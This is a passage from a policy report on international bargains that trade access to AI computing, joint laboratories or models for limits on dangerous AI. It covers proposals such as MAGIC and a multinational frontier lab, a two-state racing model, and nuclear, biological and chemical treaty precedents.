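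| Superintelligence draft (Scher and colleagues) | Supervised ownership and purchase of chips | Obey training caps and research bans; admit inspectors | The United States and China | Loses chip supplies; may face sanctions, and force if it pursues superintelligence |

O'Keefe's plan is the only one in the table with both a substantial reward for a poor country and a definite penalty for staying out. The plans by Belfield and by Scher and colleagues rely mostly on the penalty. Those by Justen, the Oxford group and Stauffacher rely on rewards, although Justen's could help to pay for sanctions on others.

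Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limit and make one of the smallest offers in return. They can ask for so much because they assume that the United States and China are already frightened enough to impose the limit together. Stauffacher does not assume that the two powers will agree, so his proposal needs most governments to want its rules, and he keeps them narrow.

The penalties are also much cheaper for the frontier states. The United States already runs export controls that could enforce Belfield's agreement or O'Keefe's, but neither O'Keefe nor Stauffacher can name a comparable source of money for the rewards. O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies have persistently struggled for funding. If a government adopted one of these plans in stages, it could easily start restricting chips years before it paid for any benefits.

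## Joint AI laboratories and shared computing power

Some researchers want states to build advanced AI together, or at least jointly own the computers, because a state that owns part of a laboratory does not have to rely on a foreign supplier to keep its promises.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes two bad choices for a country that cannot build frontier models itself. If it relies on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can cut off the service, hold back the best versions, copy sensitive data or worsen the terms of trade. If it avoids those systems, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that several together can keep some freedom of choice.

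A contract could give some of the same protection. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, for "enforceable guarantees" of safe and lasting access to computing power, data and models. But the guarantee would matter most in a dispute with the United States, and the other six members would have trouble enforcing it.

Common ownership makes limits harder to enforce. Shutting a co-owner out of its own laboratory is much harder than cutting off a customer, unless the founding treaty lets members suspend one another.

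People often call a joint AI project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The name covers at least three designs, which would affect limits on dangerous AI differently. A laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced systems would tighten the limits. A laboratory that competes with today's leading companies would add another frontier developer. A public computing facility well below the frontier would have little effect on the limits.

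### How CERN works

CERN runs the world's largest particle physics laboratory, near Geneva. European states founded it in 1954 to share the cost of basic research that none of them could afford alone, according to *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration* (Schukraft, 2004). It builds and operates particle accelerators that physicists from universities around the world come to use. In 2004 it had a support staff of about 2,500 and a budget of about 1 billion Swiss francs a year. About a third of its users, some 2,000 physicists, came from non-member countries. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that by 2008 the budget was over $900 million and nearly 9,000 physicists were taking part in its experiments.

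CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote on the governing council, the same as Bulgaria. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, while the budget and the scale of contributions need two-thirds. Universities and institutes also contribute equipment and labour. *Towards the European strategy for particle physics* notes that most of the major contributions to CERN's experiments now come from outside the laboratory.

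Some of this would suit AI well. States could pool money for a computer that none could buy alone, let members contribute equipment or staff instead of cash, and open the computer to researchers from non-member countries. Equal votes would reassure small members that the largest contributor could not take over.

Other features of CERN depend on the kind of science it does. Under its convention, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. An AI laboratory could not publish the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons without defeating the limit on dangerous AI. Its members would also have to agree on who may sell its models and who keeps the profits, a question that does not arise for a discovery like the Higgs boson. And many governments would want the models for their armed forces.

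Accelerators also stay useful for much longer than AI chips. In 2004, Schukraft expected the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction, to keep CERN at the forefront of research for at least 10 to 15 years. An AI laboratory's members would have to keep buying new chips, probably at rising prices, which a finance ministry that likes CERN's steady budget might strongly dislike.

The phrase "CERN for AI" originally referred to open research. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call to the American scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted a large international collaboration to do foundational research and share its results globally.

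*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an influential early version of the wider idea, divided between two institutions. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so that they could work on reducing the risks. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced AI and distribute it to societies that lack it. The paper compared only the Safety Project to CERN. Its precedents for the Collaborative were Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank.

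Ho and colleagues suggested, "more speculatively", that joint development or wider access could encourage states to join a system of AI rules. They also saw problems with both bodies. The Collaborative might be unable to share general-purpose systems widely because they also have dangerous uses. Many of the intended recipients also lack the infrastructure and training to use them. Companies might refuse to show their models to the Safety Project, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

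### A laboratory with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design, in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would make cloud companies block all training runs elsewhere above 10^24 FLOP, a cap that Scher and colleagues also chose two years later. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 had already taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, some 20 times the cap. Members would also refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

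This arrangement is closer to the Baruch Plan of 1946 than to the NPT, since no state would be allowed to build the forbidden systems on its own. The United States and China would therefore give up far more than Malawi would.

The laboratory would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and try to develop versions it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable ones, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far that safer designs of this kind will work.

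Security would be much tighter than at CERN. The laboratory would keep its most sensitive systems off the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo strict background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and face prison for revealing classified information. They could not do similar work after leaving. A country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China, might host the laboratory.

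In return for accepting the ban, every member would share in what the laboratory produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be scientific discoveries made with narrow systems, such as extensions of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The laboratory would check each discovery for danger and release it to all members, since giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems might follow if the laboratory judged them safe enough, and members would divide the profits, though the paper gives no formula for doing so.

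Developing states have a reason to favor this arrangement. They currently have little influence over the companies that build AI, and Hausenloy and colleagues think they would probably be among those harmed most by dangerous systems. But membership would give them only limited access to the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that including every state would weaken security, and suggest that many states join the ban while few take part in the most advanced research.

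The laboratory might even have to keep safety findings from its own members. If its researchers found a way to get the same ability from a smaller and more predictable model, a developer elsewhere could apply the method to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. The consortium would therefore screen such research before showing it to scientists in member countries. Bolivia, for example, might receive a new medicine from the laboratory without learning how capable the laboratory's AI had become.

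If it worked, the consortium would tighten limits on catastrophic AI risks more than any other kind of joint laboratory, because its design includes a ban on everyone else. A disaster could then start only in the consortium's own laboratory, where the limit would be its promise to stop when it could not prove a system safe. The governments responsible for enforcing that promise would also expect a share of the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose a voting rule for deciding whether to stop.

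They also set aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban advanced development at home and then turn those bans into a treaty. The ban would be harder to impose now than in 2023 because companies have since trained models far above the cap.

### A laboratory that competes at the frontier

The *Blueprint* has 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. It proposes a joint laboratory that would build frontier models alongside American and Chinese companies, without forbidding anyone else from building them.

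The members would be "AI bridge powers", countries that have engineers, data and computers but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues do not list them, but a related proposal, Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), mentions Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The members would have to close a large gap in computing power. By the count that Abecassis and colleagues use, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States.

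Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about recruiting researchers. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggest that bridge powers could "call home" many of them. The count includes people born elsewhere who now work in California and may earn very large salaries there, so it is better evidence of where these researchers come from than of how many would leave.

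The partnership would have a few core sites so that the best researchers could work together, which means some members would not host one. Appointed managers would run it with considerable freedom, overseen by member states, because the need for consensus has slowed other international projects. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and receive licences and access in proportion. Countries could join at different levels, from founding member to research partner. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN's proportional contributions as a model but do not adopt its equal votes or propose another voting rule. A large contributor would presumably ask for more say, particularly over whether to release a model.

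**Cost.** Abecassis and colleagues project these prices for the most expensive training run and the most expensive computing cluster in each year:

| Year | One leading training run | One leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The prices of training runs leave out researchers' salaries, and a leading company may pay for several runs in a year. Abecassis and colleagues base their projections on past growth rates and warn readers to treat the results with caution. Other forecasts they cite put the cost of the leading cluster in 2028 at between $10 billion and hundreds of billions of dollars.

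Against this, Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in European Union commitments to AI computing. That would buy about one leading cluster at the 2028 price, but Europe plans to spread the chips over several sites. They argue that a partnership need not match American spending, since the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less. They add that it could also bet on new methods, particularly for making models reliable enough for hospitals, banks and governments. These hopes are reasonable, but frontier companies can also look for better methods and have more chips to test them on.

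The main security concern is that a foreign owner of the partnership's computers could steal data, tamper with a model or cut off access in a crisis. The partnership could begin by renting computers but should move to machines that members own on their own territory. This protection would be incomplete, since the chips would mostly be American, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to them. If the US government stopped chip sales or attached conditions to them, the partnership would face much of the dependence it was meant to avoid.

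**Who receives the results.** The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members, release them openly or mix these methods. As an illustration, Abecassis and colleagues assume licences that give companies in member countries guaranteed, cheap access. They also expect a project with many owners to spread its technology more widely than a single state would, because members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold it. Potential recipients would welcome this, but it would be a drawback if the model were dangerous.

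Nearly all developing states fail to qualify as bridge powers, because a country must already have substantial AI resources to count as one. India or Brazil might qualify. Others could perhaps join as research partners or buy licences. Abecassis and colleagues say that a successful partnership could serve as a global public good for non-members too, but their proposal reserves no computing time, money or votes for poorer countries.

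Using open-weight models might be simpler for these countries than building a joint laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues say in one place that open models trail the best closed ones by more than six months, and in another that the gap is only three months for some abilities. Most businesses could tolerate either delay. The stronger argument Abecassis and colleagues make against relying on open models is that frontier states may stop their companies from releasing them once they are dangerous enough, which would leave countries that had relied on them with nothing new to download. A strict limit on AI that could cause a catastrophe would have the same effect, so countries that expect one have more reason to want their own laboratory.

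The partnership would promise responsible development, but Abecassis and colleagues do not propose a cap on its training runs or a list of systems it must never build. If it succeeded, it would add another frontier developer without making limits on dangerous AI any stricter. People also disagree about whether this would speed up the race between developers.

A joint laboratory could also change who supports a limit. Abecassis and colleagues expect that members with their own frontier models would have more weight in negotiations, which they could use to demand strict rules from Washington and Beijing. But the members would also own a laboratory worth billions that a strict rule might close. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid the training runs described in the *Blueprint*, and a government that had just paid for its share of one might well oppose the cap. The founders could reduce this problem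 by writing a limit into the partnership's charter before buying the chips.

Belfield has proposed a joint laboratory that would include a frontier state. The United States would lead it, and allied governments and companies would pool money for very large computing clusters. Access to the chips would be the main reason to join. Belfield thinks the laboratory could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or country. Its effect on the number of frontier developers would depend on whether American companies moved their most advanced work into it or kept that work separate.

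European governments have taken a step toward what the *Blueprint* proposes. In December 2026 they agreed to work with private companies to set up a European Future AI Lab for frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of just over €1 billion. By the *Blueprint*'s projections, that is less than half the cost of one leading training run in 2027. The lab will need much more money, or free use of Europe's public computers, to compete with the largest companies.

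### Public computing below the frontier

Most existing shared computing is for researchers and smaller companies. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools public supercomputers across its member states. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Union extended it in 2024 to include "AI Factories", which offer European users capacity for AI training. Germany's Jupiter machine has 24,000 AI chips, and the *Blueprint* forecasts that five larger "gigafactories" will have more than 100,000 each by 2027. India has about 38,000 publicly supported chips. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* describes a proposed Indian platform, Maitri, for sharing access.

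*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that researchers who use such facilities do not govern them. A researcher in Lisbon may get time on a EuroHPC machine but has no vote on what the machine is used for. A researcher in Lusaka is worse off, because the AI Factories serve Europeans. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that public facilities modelled on the European, American and Japanese ones have an explicit duty to serve developing countries, with development banks and donors helping to pay.

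Nigeria has proposed that African countries combine their computers so that researchers can do large-scale AI work that no single country could support, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*. The continent has few large machines to combine, so a pool would also need new money. One possible source is a Global Fund for AI, which a July 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General proposed to help every country obtain a minimum of computing power, data, models and skills. Contributions would be voluntary, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

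Others have looked for existing funds to copy. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) compares several that pay for public goods in poorer countries, including the Adaptation Fund, which helps them cope with climate change. *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), from the UN's Internet Governance Forum, describes a session whose organisers suggested a Global Alliance for Computational Power and looked to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, for lessons. Gavi may be an awkward model because a vaccine can protect a child for years after one purchase, while a computing centre needs electricity and engineers every day and new chips every few years.

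These programmes are forms of aid or research policy, and none is presented as something given in exchange for supporting limits on dangerous AI. They select users mainly by workplace and by whether a project serves the public. Individual facilities may have safety rules in their terms of use. European developers must also obey the EU's AI Act, but it would apply equally if they rented computing power from a commercial provider.

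The operator of a shared computing pool could require more, because it already decides who gets computing time. It could serve only countries that had adopted the limit, and could monitor what users trained. Access would be a stronger inducement for a university with no other large machine than for a company that can rent chips from a cloud provider.

Even a modest public machine could cross the stricter proposed limits. Suppose each of Jupiter's 24,000 chips can do about 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. The machine would reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in both MAGIC and the superintelligence draft, in a little over a day. It could match GPT-4's training run in about 24 days and reach 10^26 FLOP, the bottom of Stauffacher's range for binding rules, in about four months. A pool of this size could operate freely under Stauffacher's rules in nearly all cases,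 but would need a supervisor under the other two proposals.

Shared computing can also support projects that involve no frontier training. In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose that a small group of middle powers and public-interest organisations build and govern shared systems over 36 months. Their pilot projects would cover green energy trade, the valuation of nature and the monitoring of biological threats. Monitoring biological threats could be useful to poorer countries and also help guard against one of the harms that limits on dangerous AI are meant to prevent.

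### Plans for the G20

The G20 looks like a natural place to negotiate shared computing because it includes the United States and China, along with India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. Think tanks that advise it have pressed for this since at least 2024, when T20 Brasil published a paper calling for a G20 agreement on fair rules for governing AI computing.

A later paper, republished in WATHI's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low- and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* (2025), made a more practical proposal. It asked the G20 to set a standard way to value computing power, data and experts' time, so that countries could contribute these to a joint project instead of cash. The *Blueprint*'s partnership would need such a standard too, because members' access would depend on what they contribute.

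The governments have agreed on much less. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) reports that the United States rejected a declaration by the G20's digital ministers in September 2025, so South Africa, which chaired the G20, could issue it only as a chair's statement. Two months later, the G20's leaders welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative at a summit that the United States boycotted. The news site iAfrica describes the initiative as a voluntary platform to widen access to computing power, training and data across the continent.

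The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026. Ahead of the leaders' summit planned for December in Miami, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). A ministers' meeting in North Carolina in September produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (US Commerce Department, 2026), which commits its supporters to invest in training workers "on a voluntary basis". It includes no shared computing and no limit on dangerous systems. At the same meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told ministers that AI was essential infrastructure (CNA, 2026, *Tech bosses press G20 to build data centres, but split on risk*). Governments that can pay could buy the chips for it from Nvidia instead of joining a shared project.

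Britain holds the presidency in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges it to seek global guardrails against loss of control over AI, and warns that it will need both the United States and China. A plan to share computing power would also need them because, by the *Blueprint*'s figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 percent. A pool that included neither could draw on only about a tenth.

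## The case that promised access weakens the limits

Opponents of a benefit-sharing bargain can accept that promising access would persuade states to sign, but they argue that the promise weakens the limits it is meant to win support for. No single author makes the whole case. AI researchers raise the worries about misuse and racing, and nuclear specialists make the legal argument, having seen states cite the NPT while building plants that could make bomb material.

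The argument has four parts. Access gives dangerous capabilities to more actors. It also brings some developers close enough to the frontier to start racing. Recipients come to treat the promise as a right and cite it against later restrictions. Finally, negotiators can hardly forbid something they have promised, so they set the limit above it. The spread of capabilities and racing can defeat a limit even if its wording never changes, while legal claims and negotiation affect the wording or how governments interpret it.

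### More actors gain dangerous capabilities

When a frontier state ships chips, trains engineers or releases a model, more people can use the technology, copy it or steal it. Dennis and colleagues see much good in benefit sharing but count this among its main risks. Wider access could help governments run intrusive surveillance and help states and terrorists develop weapons, including biological ones. It is also harder to secure every site equally well as the number of sites grows, and a thief only needs to break into the least secure one. Poor countries might suffer most from an attack because they have the least money to respond. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm could entirely outweigh the benefits.

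Sharing only safety research would not fully avoid the problem. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes a "safety-capability entanglement" in which work on some safety measures also makes AI systems more capable, and some measures need advanced systems to work.

One reply is that much of this diffusion would happen anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models keeps falling. A bargain is responsible only for the diffusion it adds. If a Kenyan university could have bought the same chips from a dealer, promising it those chips changes little. But the downloads involve models that their owners had already released, so they are weak evidence about systems that owners would keep private without a bargain.

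Suppliers can also monitor how customers use what they share. A cloud company, for instance, can classify its customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. This could make a bargain safer than ordinary trade if a government accepted monitored computing in place of chips it would have bought and run unobserved. But some AI benefits are much harder to monitor than others, and suppliers can't monitor how model weights are used once they have been downloaded.

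A third reply is that sharing safer systems does not change a ban that binds every state. That is true, but the ban may become harder to enforce. A country needs large computers to secretly break a cap on training runs. Once it has 50,000 chips, it could break the cap, so inspectors have another site to visit.

The nuclear inspectors' workload grew faster than their budget. Between 1984 and 2004, according to Zarate's chapter in the volume edited by Sokolski, the weapons-usable material under IAEA safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states rose from 19.5 to 121 tonnes. The safeguards budget, adjusted for inflation, rose from $45.7 million to $104.9 million, so spending per tonne fell from about $2.3 million to under $0.9 million. These figures do not separate material that came from foreign help from material that states produced for themselves, so they cannot show how much of the workload resulted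 from that help. Political scientists have also tested statistically whether nuclear assistance led to weapons programmes, and have reached different conclusions.

### A lagging developer comes close enough to race

Some researchers fear that having more developers at the frontier would push them to skip safety tests. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, using a mathematical model of two states competing for a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage.

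Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each round it either waits or deploys a version of the technology at or below its level. A state at level 2, for example, can choose the weaker level-1 version, which is safer because the state understands it better. After each round, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

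Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. The winner scores 0, the loser scores −*e*, and both states score −1 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures the states' enmity and ranges from 0 to 1. When *e* is 0.9, losing is nearly as bad for a state as a disaster.

If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting has an expected payoff of −*e*/2. The safer version has a chance *d* of causing a disaster and a chance *p* of ending the race one way or another. A state that deploys it accepts an expected loss of *d* but avoids a share *p* of the expected loss from waiting, so it deploys when *pe*/2 is greater than *d*. States deploy sooner when they are more hostile or their technology is more likely to work.

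A laggard at level 1 has a worse choice, because it does not understand even the level-1 version well. The table shows the model's solutions for one set of values, most of which come from an example in the draft. A state that deploys the strongest version it can has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1 percent if it deploys one level below its knowledge. Each state has a 1 percent chance per round of moving up, and the level-2 version fails harmlessly 75 percent of the time. Where the model allows several outcomes, the table uses the least dangerous one, as Stafford and colleagues do.

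| Enmity | Laggard's position | Its chance of winning per attempt | What it does | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Level 1, poor technology | 1% | Waits | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | Level 1, better technology | 3% | Gambles | 41% |
| 0.9 | Level with the leader | 13% | Deploys the safer version | 6.8% |
| 0.15 | Level 1, better technology | 3% | Waits | 3.4% |
| 0.15 | Level with the leader | 13% | Deploys the safer version | 6.8% |

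In the model, when rivals are very hostile, giving the laggard a little help is far worse than giving it none. Without help, its 1 percent chance of winning does not justify an 11 percent chance of disaster, so it stays out of the race. If a little help raises its chance of winning to 3 percent, it takes the risk, because waiting means almost certain defeat and defeat is nearly as bad as disaster. The better level-1 technology also improves the leader's safer version. Full catch-up makes the race less dangerous, because the former laggard can use that safer version too, at a tenth or less of the risk.

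When rivals mind losing much less, closing the gap between them doubles the risk, because both were content to wait while one was ahead but no longer are once they are level. With these numbers, this happens only in a narrow range of enmity. When enmity is between about 0.17 and 0.79, closing the gap barely changes the risk.

So the model supports the opponents of sharing in some conditions and their critics in others. For sharing to calm a race, several assumptions have to hold:

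- the rivals are very hostile, and the laggard is already capable enough to gamble;
- the help brings the laggard level with the leader, or close to it;
- the laggard learns how to deploy the technology safely, as well as how to make it stronger;
- a safer version exists that still has a decent chance of winning;
- both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

Helping the leader pull further ahead can also make the race less intense, because a competitor with no hope of catching up gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating either result as a general policy. Reducing enmity is a safer aim, because in their model it never increases the risk.

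Shared safety research can also raise the chance of disaster. In another of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, a new safety technique cuts the risk of deploying the strongest available version from 22 to 16 percent. Before the cut, both states hold back while one is behind, and the overall chance of disaster is about 4 percent. Afterward, both deploy their strongest version at once, and the overall chance rises to about 17 percent. A large enough safety improvement would bring the overall chance back down.

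A bargain that lets inspectors count chips would also reveal something about rivals' capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that revealing such information can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether the states discover that their capabilities are close together or far apart.

These models apply to relatively few of the states that might receive access. Letting Malawi's hospitals use a foreign model through an API would not lead Malawi to join a race for strategic advantage. The worry is more serious for chip exports to a rich Gulf state, technology transfers to China, or a joint laboratory meant to compete at the frontier. The models also don't include a treaty. If a limit on catastrophically dangerous AI held, neither rival could lawfully deploy such a system, however close the race was. Racing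 is a reason to doubt that the limit would hold, especially when a bargain leaves a hostile state almost able to win.

### A promise becomes a legal claim

Treaties usually promise access in broad terms, because nobody knows at the time of signing what the recipients will need. If part of the shared technology later turns out to be dangerous and suppliers try to restrict it, the recipients can argue that the restriction breaks the treaty. The suppliers then have to show both that the technology is dangerous and that the treaty allows them to restrict it.

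Article IV of the NPT is the main example. Zarate found that no draft of the treaty submitted to the negotiating committee before August 1967 mentioned a right to nuclear energy. Latin American governments had just put such a right into their regional treaty, and the Soviet Union proposed the word "inalienable". Other delegations then asked for more. Romania wanted an "absolute right", Nigeria wanted a legal duty to transfer materials and technology, and Spain wanted the article to cover reactor and fuel technology explicitly. Zarate reports that the committee rejected these three requests. He also counts a Mexican proposal for a duty to help as a failure, though much of its wording resembles the duty in the final text.

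Iran later claimed a right that the committee had declined to write down. In 2003 the IAEA learned that Iran had concealed sensitive nuclear work for nearly two decades. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the UN Security Council later ordered it to suspend all production of nuclear fuel. Iranian officials replied that Iran had a "specific and undeniable right" to enrich uranium, and that neither the board nor the Security Council could limit that right. Even the usual broad reading of Article IV does not support this claim, because under that reading a state must still comply with its safeguards agreement.

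The United States has interpreted Article IV more narrowly. Christopher Ford, a State Department official, told the 2005 review conference that the phrase "fullest possible" in the duty to facilitate exchange implies that cooperation may have limits. Under this interpretation, a supplier could refuse help that would encourage proliferation. At the 2026 conference, according to a United Nations transcript, Japan's delegate called non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful uses "a single interdependent whole".

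Neither argument gives a number at which enrichment must stop. The NPT sets no limit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*, and the 3.67 percent cap that Iran once accepted came from a separate agreement in 2015. The article was correcting the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who said in December 2026 that the treaty allows civilian enrichment up to 3.75 percent. By then Iran had enriched uranium to close to 60 percent. The next day, Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3 percent ceiling, saying that no binding instrument contained one, according to PressTV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026).

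Other governments can use the argument on Iran's behalf. Russia's envoy to the IAEA cited the "inalienable right" when he dismissed an American call for Iran to abandon its nuclear programme, according to *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. Moscow could thus support Iran without defending an Iranian bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's control over the steps before a bomb has loosened, but its ban on weapons has not. The United States wants Iran to give up enrichment altogether, and the treaty does not clearly require that of a state in good standing. Article II still forbids Iran to build a bomb, and Article IV did not protect Iran from Security Council orders or from the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026.

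The failure of the 2026 review conference supports this case less than it first appears to. The conference's president called a sentence about Iran "a very important reason" for the lack of agreement, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The sentence said that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, so the dispute was over restating the ban rather than over access. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that members still expressed general support for the treaty.

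The treaties on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises, which developing states have used mainly to argue against export controls. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies the NPT's phrase "fullest possible exchange" to peaceful biology. It also requires members to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is more specific. It bars members from keeping restrictions on one another's peaceful chemical trade that conflict with their obligations under the convention, and it requires them to review their trade rules accordingly.

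The dispute centres on the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly rich countries that coordinates export licences for materials and equipment useful in making these weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with imported ingredients. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and other developing states have argued that a country that has joined the conventions should not face a second set of rules written by a group it cannot easily join. The group's members reply that the conventions also forbid them to help anyone make such weapons, and that they meet this duty through licensing.

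Developing states won some concessions in the chemical case. In 1992, while governments were completing the convention, the Australia Group promised to review its export controls with the aim of removing them for convention members that fully complied. But the group never disbanded, and its members still license exports to countries in the convention. India, long a critic of the controls, joined the group in 2018. The ban on chemical weapons stayed strict, and by 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that convention members had declared.

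In the biological case, the argument over access became part of a longer negotiation over inspections. From 1995 to 2001 governments tried to write a protocol for checking compliance, and several developing states wanted it to strengthen Article X and restrain export controls. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, mainly because it thought the inspections would catch few violators and could expose defence and business secrets. The dispute over access made agreement harder, but it was not the main reason the protocol failed. The ban and the export controls both survived, and the convention still has no inspectorate. In 2022 members began to negotiate cooperation and verification together again.

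Article IV helped Iran more than Articles X and XI helped the critics of export controls, probably because Iran already had centrifuges. A legal claim is more useful for keeping a technology than for getting it from an unwilling supplier. A legal claim to AI would probably also help a state most with chips or weights it already held.

### Negotiators draw the line above the promise

A promise of access can also weaken a limit before anyone signs the agreement. Suppose ministers promise every region a computing centre able to train an open model as large as DeepSeek-V3. The cap in the superintelligence draft would make that promise impossible to keep from the day it took effect. The negotiators could withdraw the offer, write an exemption or raise the cap. The recipients and the companies selling the chips would prefer an exemption or a higher cap.

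A promise tied to the frontier would cause more trouble. If recipients are promised models one generation behind the best, what they are owed rises whenever the best models improve. Sooner or later, the promised models would exceed a limit set at a fixed level of danger, and each time that happened, the recipients would have a reason to ask for a higher limit.

Negotiators of the NPT discussed where to put such a line. In 1966 the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared the route to a bomb to "a long ladder with many rungs" and said that a ban on only the final act of manufacture would come late in the process. Burma's delegate identified the production of fissionable material as an important dividing line. The final treaty prohibited making or acquiring the weapon but allowed states to produce the material under safeguards.

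The promise of peaceful nuclear energy helps explain this choice. Because power reactors make plutonium, a strict ban at the Burmese line would have left little to share. Another reason is that industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan wanted nuclear industries of their own, and would have resisted a lower line even if the treaty had offered poor countries nothing.

Governments relied on inspection to make the higher line safe, but inspection worked less well for fuel plants than for reactors. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, yet its goal is to detect diversion of such material within a month. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT calculated that inspectors at a large plant for separating plutonium would have to tolerate as much as 246 kilograms of apparently missing plutonium a year to avoid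 frequent false alarms. That is enough for 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms each. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that as people recognised these failures, they stopped treating the detection goals as standards. Anyone who answers the objection by saying that suppliers can monitor shared AI systems should first show that the monitoring works on the particular system.

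Negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did refuse to loosen its limits in one case. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and mines, and Brazil twice asked for the treaty to protect a right to develop such devices. The negotiators refused because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. Article V instead promises members without nuclear weapons a share in any benefits of peaceful explosions, at a price that excludes research costs, without giving them the explosives themselves.

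The MAGIC consortium would at first do something similar, sharing discoveries but not the models that made them. But the nuclear arrangement was never tested by demand for something valuable, since by 1995 the IAEA had not received a single request for a peaceful explosion. A frontier AI model would be worth much more to a government than a nuclear explosive for digging canals, and a finished product would be a poorer substitute for the model itself.

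Negotiators could also set the limit before promising access, and state in the treaty that the limit takes precedence if the two conflict. The NPT includes the words "in conformity with" for this purpose, but gives no body the final say on which uses are peaceful. An AI treaty could give a body that authority, but the promise would then be worth less to recipients, because that body could take away a model or computing centre they had come to depend on.

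## The case against making access conditional

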